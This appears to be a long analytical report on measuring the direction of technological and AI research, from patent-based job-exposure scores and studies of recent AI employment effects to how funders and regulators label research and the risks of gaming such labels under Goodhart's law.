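Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 2 percent. In the second, one task has an exposure of 8 percent and the rest have none. Mean exposure is 2 percent in both, but concentration is zero in the first and 12 squared percentage points in the second. The theory predicts that workers in the second occupation will do better, because they can spend more time on their other three tasks. Automatic telephone exchanges took over nearly everything that operators did, while a program that files expense reports gives an economist more time for economics.

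The census data mostly fit this theory. Employment after ten years was 11 to 13 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure, and about 6 to 7 points higher for the same increase in concentration. Much like Autor and colleagues, the researchers also predicted patenting from earlier breakthroughs, here in other fields, such as advances in data storage that later led to new computing patents. The results hardly changed.

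These effects are large on average but of little use for predicting what will happen to one occupation. In the simplest ten-year comparison, the two exposure numbers explain only about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations in the same decade. They explain more of the differences between broad groups. From 1910 to 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated fifth. Exposure, together with growth in each industry's patents, accounts for 1.1 points of that gap. Schmidt and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each decade from the same employment data they were trying to explain, so even this result isn't a forecast.

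The measure also failed between 1880 and 1920, when the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schmidt and colleagues suggest several reasons, including inconsistent census categories and technology that may have helped workers more than it replaced them. They focused on the years after 1910, when the data are better.

The relationship between exposure and employment also changed during the twentieth century. Patents close to manual tasks were associated with lower employment throughout, but patents close to cognitive tasks were associated with higher employment from 1910 to 1970 and lower employment from 1960 to 2020. Schmidt and colleagues think that early office machines complemented mental work, whereas computers increasingly took it over. The same exposure score could therefore be associated with higher employment for accountants in 1930 and lower employment in 1990,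 and the score alone would not have shown the change.

Historical job descriptions written by a language model can also be hard to check. Schmidt and colleagues found that the model's task lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 resembled the official ones much more than chance would predict. But the 2010 lists were especially close, and the researchers suspect that the model had access to the official descriptions online. There are no official lists from the nineteenth century to copy or check against. In a comment published with the study, William Kerr worried that the model might project today's knowledge onto the past and recommended that people grade the older lists.

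In another comment, Christina Patterson questioned the concentration result. She asked a language model for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator, and it returned twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. She considered most of these to be parts of one task, connecting calls. An invention that eliminated the operator's job would then seem to affect many tasks, while one that affected only something minor would look concentrated. Exposed jobs may therefore have survived because their main task was unaffected, rather than because workers moved to other tasks. Schmidt replied that splitting an important task into several entries gives it more weight, which may be roughly what one wants.

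### What the study implies for AI

Over the past century, technology shifted demand toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse this. In their main scenario for the next decade, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated, and demand for managers falls 0.59 percent a year relative to middle-wage manual jobs.

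This forecast makes almost no use of AI patents, which enter only through an estimate of new products. Some of the model's settings, such as how readily machines replace workers, come from the history. The researchers assume that AI can do any cognitive task requiring less than a year of training, and that tasks requiring one to five years are half as exposed. They also assume the cost of AI falls by about 14 percent a year, as the cost of computers did between 1984 and 2015. When they used a different published exposure score, the fall for educated occupations nearly doubled, to 1.21 percent a year.

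Kerr notes that the forecast fits Webb's ranking, in which AI patents mostly affect highly paid work. Both approaches assume that AI will replace people in the tasks it can do, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. Kerr also thinks the pattern of exposure could change completely if companies combine AI with robots, because manual jobs would then be exposed too.

### AI exposure scores and recent employment

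Several teams have compared AI exposure with what has happened to jobs since ChatGPT's release. A review from Brookings finds that the results conflict:

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | Records from the payroll company ADP | Employment fell more for young workers in exposed occupations, with little difference for older ones |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) | US government household survey | Unemployment rose less in exposed occupations |
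| Iscenko and Millet (2026) | Job postings | Postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began before ChatGPT |

The first two findings can both be true. The payroll data are detailed enough to separate young workers in particular occupations, while the household survey has a much smaller sample. An occupation could employ fewer beginners without many of its experienced workers losing their jobs. Young people who never get a first job in an occupation may also not be counted among its unemployed.

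Iscenko and Millet think rising interest rates fit the timing of the fall in job postings better than AI does, and Brookings mentions another 2026 study with similar results. Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how easily people can do them from home and how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic. An exposure score could therefore predict falling employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

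Evidence from other places is also mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies adopting AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. On online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. Exposure seems to matter most where customers can switch to AI immediately, without reorganising a company. This somewhat supports the idea that exposure scores identify what AI can do, even if they poorly predict how quickly employers will act on it.

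The result of a test can also depend on which score is used, although Eckhardt and Goldschlag reached broadly the same conclusion with several exposure measures. Exposure and actual use often rank occupations differently. Some clerical occupations, for example, have high exposure but low use. A successful test of the popular scores that don't use patents would not validate Webb's patent-based score, which is almost unrelated to two of them.

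Brookings considers all of this evidence too early to settle much, because earlier technologies took years or decades to affect employment statistics and AI is changing quickly. A null result for the chatbots of 2023 would be weak evidence about the effects of the agents companies are using in late 2026.

### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported use of patent text is to rank occupations by their exposure to a technology that has already spread. Several such rankings were consistent with later employment data, but no measure of research shares has been tested in the same way.

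For shares, even clean energy doesn't help as much as one might expect. Suppose the patent codes capture only half of all clean-energy patents every year. Then

log(measured share) = log(½) + log(true share)

and because the first term never changes, the estimated response to energy prices is the same as if the codes had captured them all. The fuel and carbon studies therefore support using the codes to detect changes, but they don't establish that 2 percent is the correct share of low-carbon patents. A published share of AI research aimed at safety, surveillance or automation has even less behind it. The growth of safety research is more believable than its level, because separate counts agree on the direction.

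For current AI, a full test against employment could take a long time. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, the effect of exposure kept growing for about five decades, although AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. Testing whether patents respond to incentives would give an answer sooner, since more than half of energy patents' response to prices came within five years. For example, researchers could check whether suppliers file more patents for AI aimed at call-centre work when their customers face a higher minimum wage. If the labels are accurate, patents for AI that call centres don't use should not increase in the same way.

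## Could these measures guide funders or regulators?

How accurate a measure needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A foundation that misjudges which topics are neglected may waste a few weeks of reading, but a regulator that wrongly classes a company as a surveillance supplier could drive away the company's customers.

### How much error each use tolerates

| Use | What the measure must get right | Accuracy needed |
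|---|---|---|
| Spotting neglected topics | Which topics are much smaller than others | Within a factor of two or three |
| Reviewing a funder's own grants | Roughly how spending divides, and which grants to read | Few missed grants, since staff can weed out false positives |
| Setting a target share | The level of the share and changes in it | Error well below the distance to the target, and stable over time |
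| Conditioning tax credits or grants on a label | Each project | Perhaps nine in ten labels correct, even after applicants learn the rules |
| Triggering regulation | Each project, with reasons that stand up in court | Almost no false positives, and a person deciding every case |

No official standard sets these levels, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Counts of safety research are already good enough to guide funders. Safety is a small part of AI research whether its share is 2 or 6 percent, and a funder who doubts this can check by reading some papers before spending anything. Estimates for surveillance range from 5.5 to 90 percent, so a funder has to choose a definition of surveillance before using them.

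A funder reviewing its own grants has the full proposals and can ask grantees what they are doing. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, a study of American spending on blood clots in the veins, shows why a search alone isn't enough. A language model accepted only 1,114 of the 2,130 eligible grants that the search found, so counting every hit would have nearly doubled the total. Two people who classified one year's grants agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95, but agreement among those two and the model was only 0.71. That level of agreement is adequate for choosing grants to read, but less so for funding decisions.

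Checking whether a target share has been met requires an accurate estimate of the share itself. Suppose a government wants 5 percent of publicly funded AI projects to be about safety, and uses the labeller from earlier examples, which has 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate. The measured share reaches 5 percent when the true share is only 3.8 percent. If the false-positive rate rises to 3 percent, a true share of 2.6 percent is enough to meet the target.

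Tax credits and grants depend on the label of each project. If 40 of 1,000 projects are about safety, the same labeller finds 32 of them and wrongly labels 19 others as safety. If every project labelled as safety gets the same payment, 37 percent of the money goes to projects that aren't about safety, and eight safety projects get nothing.

Regulation needs a much lower false-positive rate. If a rule covers 1 percent of projects and the labeller finds 80 percent of those, the rate has to be below about 0.09 percent for nine in ten flagged projects to fall under the rule. Nobody has shown that a measure of automation, surveillance or safety is that accurate. Showing this would mean checking about 3,300 irrelevant documents and finding no false positives.

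An American case shows what can happen when officials attach penalties to a label. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities told the recipients of more than 1,400 grants that it was cancelling them. Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to identify grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the grants it flagged was for an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The employee who wrote the prompts testified that he hadn't defined DEI in them, according to the Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*, and the judge found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully reviewed the answers. The judge ruled in May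 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional, mainly because they punished viewpoints and DOGE had no authority to make them, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed either problem.

### Nine policies for worker-friendly AI

Many policies can influence the direction of AI without labelling any research. Acemoglu and colleagues list nine directions for encouraging pro-worker AI, while conceding that it is hard to target work that complements people "in the abstract". They don't say which of the nine require someone to identify such AI in advance, but it mostly follows from how each would work:

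| Policy direction | Must someone identify pro-worker AI in advance? |
|---|---|
| Use public spending to shape AI in health care and education | Partly, because buyers must judge particular tools |
| Build AI expertise in government | No |
| Direct research grants toward pro-worker AI | Yes |
| Hold competitions for prizes instead of buying to a specification | Partly, but judges can test finished entries |
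| Tax labour and investment in equipment or software more equally | No |
| Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies | No |
| Give workers a voice in how companies develop and use AI | No, though limits on monitoring need a definition of monitoring |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use as training data | No |
| Loosen occupational licensing | No |

Only the grants clearly depend on such a judgement. Even there, reviewers could recognise from a proposal the topic that Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, which is how to design AI that supports workers' decisions and learning. They also note that some combinations of people and AI perform worse than either alone, so a project can aim to support workers and still fail to do so.

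The tax proposal doesn't depend on labels. The United States taxes companies that hire people more heavily than those that invest in algorithms to automate the work. A government could equalise the rates without classifying software by its purpose. A special tax credit for pro-worker AI would still face the labelling problem, because the government would have to decide which software qualifies.

Public purchasing falls in between. Federal incentives and penalties helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10 percent to nearly all of them in less than a decade. But an official can easily check whether a hospital has electronic records, and would have a much harder time checking whether a diagnostic tool makes nurses' expertise more valuable.

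Two offices could install identical AI software and deserve different labels, because the label depends on how staff use the time it saves. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners at the US patent office had used at least one of its AI search tools. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call these tools pro-worker because examiners could spend the time they save on deeper comparisons between inventions. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tools may just save labour.

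### What funders and regulators use now

No AI law seems to rely on the share of research with a particular aim, and no AI funder seems to set its budget by that share. Regulators mostly look at models and products. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts systems largely by intended use, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that build such models must evaluate them. The law exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

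Intended use is a stronger form of stated purpose than a sentence in a research paper, because the company selling a product sets it out in instructions and technical documents and can face penalties if these are misleading. Systems for monitoring employees' performance count as high-risk under the Act, so European regulators have a legal category for workplace surveillance without having to classify any research.

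Evaluations could also help distinguish AI that assists people from AI that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing how well people perform together with an AI. Developers would first test the AI alone, then with simulated users, and finally with real participants when a system is close to release. The last stage is slow and expensive, but it measures how much the AI helps people, which can't be measured from a patent or abstract. It still wouldn't show whether an employer uses the improvement to give staff harder work or to employ fewer of them. Evaluations also come after the research, so funders can't use them to find topics nobody is working on.

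### Counting medical research by its wording

The closest working model of a research-direction indicator comes from medicine. Since 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has used software to sort its awards by topic. The software uses each award's title, summary and aims to assign it to categories, of which there are now more than 300. According to NIH, its 27 institutes and centres used to sort their own awards, sometimes by different definitions, and Congress required a common tool in 2006. Each project's full cost counts in every category it matches, so the category totals can't be added together. For example, a study of depression in older men with diabetes could add its whole budget to four totals.

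NIH uses the categories to report spending after the fact and says they don't affect which proposals it funds. But NIAID, its institute for allergy and infectious diseases, advised applicants to name every relevant disease in the title, summary and aims, since a key term in the title would almost certainly put the project in that category. It also warned that the software would count a project as lung cancer research if the summary said the project would not study lung cancer. NIAID gave this advice to make the labels accurate, but applicants could also use it to get a more flattering label.

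As with safety papers, a correct label doesn't show that a project will help anyone. In *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy*, three senior psychiatrists rated 428 projects from 2018 that NIH had classed as schizophrenia research. All three judged 71 percent of the projects very unlikely to improve patients' symptoms or quality of life within 20 years. They agreed much less about which projects were likely to do so, and basic research can take longer than 20 years to benefit patients.

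In 2025, NIH told staff to have DEI language removed from awards that didn't support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing awards to see how this affected category counts. Among projects that kept their funding and had been in the category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7 percent of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

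The names had been informative before the edits. Among new awards with clinical trial results, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black populations. Reviewers examined 50 of the projects that had lost both the name and the category, and judged that 42 had met the category's definition a year earlier. Projects like these accounted for about a fifth of the fall in reported spending on minority health in the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed.

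The funder had ordered these edits, so applicants weren't gaming the system. It is also unclear whether the research stayed the same. In 49 of 70 projects whose summaries no longer named the population, the new summary had also recast an aim or another part of the study concerning that population. The reviewers found no usable evidence about recent work for 27 of the 50 randomly chosen projects.

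### When donors label their own spending

Software assigns the labels at NIH, while aid donors assign their own under a system run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since 1998 donors have given each project a score, called a Rio marker, of 2 if tackling climate change is a principal objective, 1 if it is a significant one, and 0 if it is neither. A separate marker for adapting to climate change followed in 2009.

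*Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) reviews the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012. Of these, 66 percent did not explicitly target adaptation, and another 8 percent had too little information to judge. One of the questionable projects was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Donors had reported $10.1 billion of adaptation-related aid, but the review supported only $2.35 billion of that.

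Some of the rejected projects may have deserved their label. The OECD had objected to an earlier study, arguing that donors can know more about a project than its short public description reveals. Weikmans and colleagues also had the resources for only one round of coding, so they could not measure how consistently they judged. But the OECD's rules require a project's documents to state the adaptation objective explicitly, and three earlier studies had rejected between 60 and 70 percent of climate labels. Neumann-Noel (2022) reviewed the literature in *Climate Aid Reporting* and found that over-reporting was large, persistent and common to most donors.

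Confusion explains part of the over-labelling. Many rejected projects were about other environmental problems, and administrative staff who knew little about climate may have done some of the scoring. But Weikmans and colleagues cite research linking over-labelling to political pressure at home, such as the strength of green parties in parliament. Donors were not paid for using the label, so they may have over-used it just to look good.

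The trend was also unreliable. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* estimates that climate finance from countries' aid budgets rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022. But the aid that donors had not screened for climate objectives fell from $37.4 billion in 2009 to $4.0 billion in 2021, so some of the increase may have come from donors screening more projects. The Center for Global Development (2020) argued that much of the recent rise in aid marked for reducing emissions came from relabelling rather than new activities.

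The OECD designed the markers to describe how far donors were taking climate into account. Most rich countries later used them as the basis for reporting on their promise to mobilise $100 billion a year. This moved the markers from one of the five uses above, reviewing grants, to another, tracking a target, which needs much greater accuracy. But the basic system still counts a project's whole cost even if only one component concerns climate, and donors decide how much of that cost to report, using percentages that range from 0 to 100.

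### Rewarding a word

Goodhart's law predicts this kind of trouble. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, when statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down after governments tried to use them for control.

Suppose a funder supports 1,000 AI projects a year, 40 of them about safety, and labels them with the same classifier as before. It then announces a bonus for projects labelled "safety". The next year's applicants propose the same research, but a tenth of those working on other subjects add two sentences about making AI more reliable. The classifier accepts 60 percent of these reworded abstracts. Safety researchers also describe their work more plainly, so the classifier now finds 38 of their 40 projects.

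| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety projects labelled "safety" | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Other projects labelled "safety", original wording | 19 of 960 | 17 of 864 |
| Other projects labelled "safety", reworded | None | 58 of 96 |
| Measured share | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| True share | 4% | 4% |
| Labels that are correct | 63% | 34% |

The measured share more than doubles without any change in the work. Most of the increase is

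(1 − true share) × fraction of other projects reworded × (acceptance rate after rewording − false-positive rate)

or 0.96 × 0.1 × 0.58, which is 5.6 percentage points. The rest comes from the six safety projects that the classifier had missed before.

A reward for "augmentation" would be even easier to get by rewording an application. An applicant building a program to settle insurance claims could replace "without human review" with "supports claims handlers", and the new description might accurately describe how some customers use the program.

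There is good evidence that researchers change their wording when it has consequences, although the recent American cases involve avoiding certain words. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study that compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of 1,967 NIH grants and found that words related to diversity disappeared at ten times the rate of control words. Grist found that 889 National Science Foundation grants mentioned "climate change" in 2023 but only 148 did in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. The foundation also approved fewer climate grants, so rewording explains only part of the fall.

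Sometimes the content of papers changes along with the wording. *Science under Threat?* (2026) looked at economics papers containing words that the American government had begun to flag. In the US papers that used these words most densely, the full texts changed in the same direction as the abstracts, although most of the estimates are imprecise. A funder offering a bonus for safety research would want the content to change, but the measured share of safety research alone can't distinguish such a change from rewording.

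Language models are also making rewording easier. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, a study of American grant proposals found that language-model use had risen sharply since 2023 and that proposals relying heavily on it were less distinctive in meaning. If proposals on different subjects sound alike, a classifier has fewer differences to sort them by.

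### What audits can catch

The funder in the example could find the problem by reading every labelled proposal, 51 in the first year and 113 in the second. A larger funder could read 100 labelled proposals chosen at random each year. It would see the proportion of correct labels fall from about 63 to 34 percent, with a margin of error of about nine points. It should also read a sample of the unlabelled proposals.

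NIH staff and their colleagues used a similar combination of software and reading in *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality*. A program picked out likely prevention research among 64,744 projects, and people then coded a stratified sample, drawn separately from different groups of projects. This lets a funder focus its reading on the projects most likely to be relevant while still sampling the rest.

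The auditors need the full proposal, because the sentences that fool the classifier would also fool anyone who read only the abstract. An applicant can add two such sentences in a minute, but adding safety experiments to the methods, budget and staffing plan takes more effort and commits the applicant to running them.

Published error rates help only if they are recent. If the funder corrected its new figure of 11.3 percent using the error rates from before the bonus, it would estimate the true share at 11.9 percent, about three times the actual share.

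The NIH case also shows that checking labels against the current text can miss the effect of edits. Of the 70 edited summaries, 63 no longer met the category's definition when read alone, so an auditor comparing labels with the new text would have found the software right nearly every time. Xie and colleagues discovered what had happened by comparing old and new summaries and by using records made for other purposes, such as clinical trial registrations. For AI projects, an auditor could use released code, test results and spending on computing.

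Even a perfect audit would miss another kind of gaming, in which researchers actually change their work to suit the measure. If the classifier recognises research on adversarial examples most easily, applicants may propose another variation on a known attack. Every label would be correct and the true share of safety research would rise, but AI systems might be no safer. Experts in the field would have to judge whether the projects were worth funding.

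### Is a poor measure better than none?

The case for measuring is that funders and governments will make these choices anyway, and without figures they rely on impressions. Acemoglu and colleagues openly rely on impressions when they judge that much investment in workplace AI isn't going in a pro-worker direction. A common definition also lets outsiders check the result, which they could hardly do when each NIH institute sorted its own awards. A biased measure can still track change if its errors stay constant, as with clean-energy patents. Weikmans and colleagues called the adaptation data "almost entirely unreliable", but they wanted to improve the labels rather than abandon them. They and others proposed that the donor, the recipient country and an international committee should each approve a project's label.

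Researchers who study how institutions evaluate science are more wary. The best-known statement of their view is the Leiden Manifesto, a set of ten principles published in *Nature* in 2015. Its first principle is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. It also warns against false precision, recommends using several indicators, and notes that indicators change the system they measure. On this view, publishing a number is risky even if its makers intend it only as background, because other people decide how to use it, as with the Rio markers.

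The precedents support the first two uses of these measures but give little support to the last two. A target share is a borderline case, and would need at least an independent body to assign the labels. Donors over-labelled their aid even without being paid directly for it, so attaching money to an AI label would probably lead to more over-labelling. Keeping applicants out of the labelling isn't enough, since NIH, the funder, changed the text that its own software read.

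### A minimum specification

An indicator that a funder could responsibly use would need at least five things:

1. A stated definition. It should specify whether the label refers to purpose, capability, later use or effect, and include borderline examples with the decision on each.
2. A fixed corpus. The indicator should cover the same collection of documents each year. If the collection or the method has to change, its makers should calculate several years both ways. NIH (2026) changed its reporting method for 2025 and had to warn readers that some of the apparent decreases weren't real.
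3. Error bounds. The published figure should be a range that allows for missed documents and false positives as well as sampling error, based on hand-checked documents from the same corpus.
4. Several definitions in parallel. Adding ethics research, for instance, can double safety's measured share of AI papers, so readers should see the figure with and without it.
5. Regular re-validation. Each year, people who don't know how the classifier labelled a document should read a new random sample in full. They should do so again whenever money or a penalty becomes attached to the label.

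An entry, with invented numbers, might read: "In 2026, 5 to 8 percent of papers at these three conferences had the safety of frontier models as their stated purpose. The share was 12 to 17 percent when papers on the reliability of any AI system were included. Two readers checked 1,200 papers in October and agreed on 85 percent of them."
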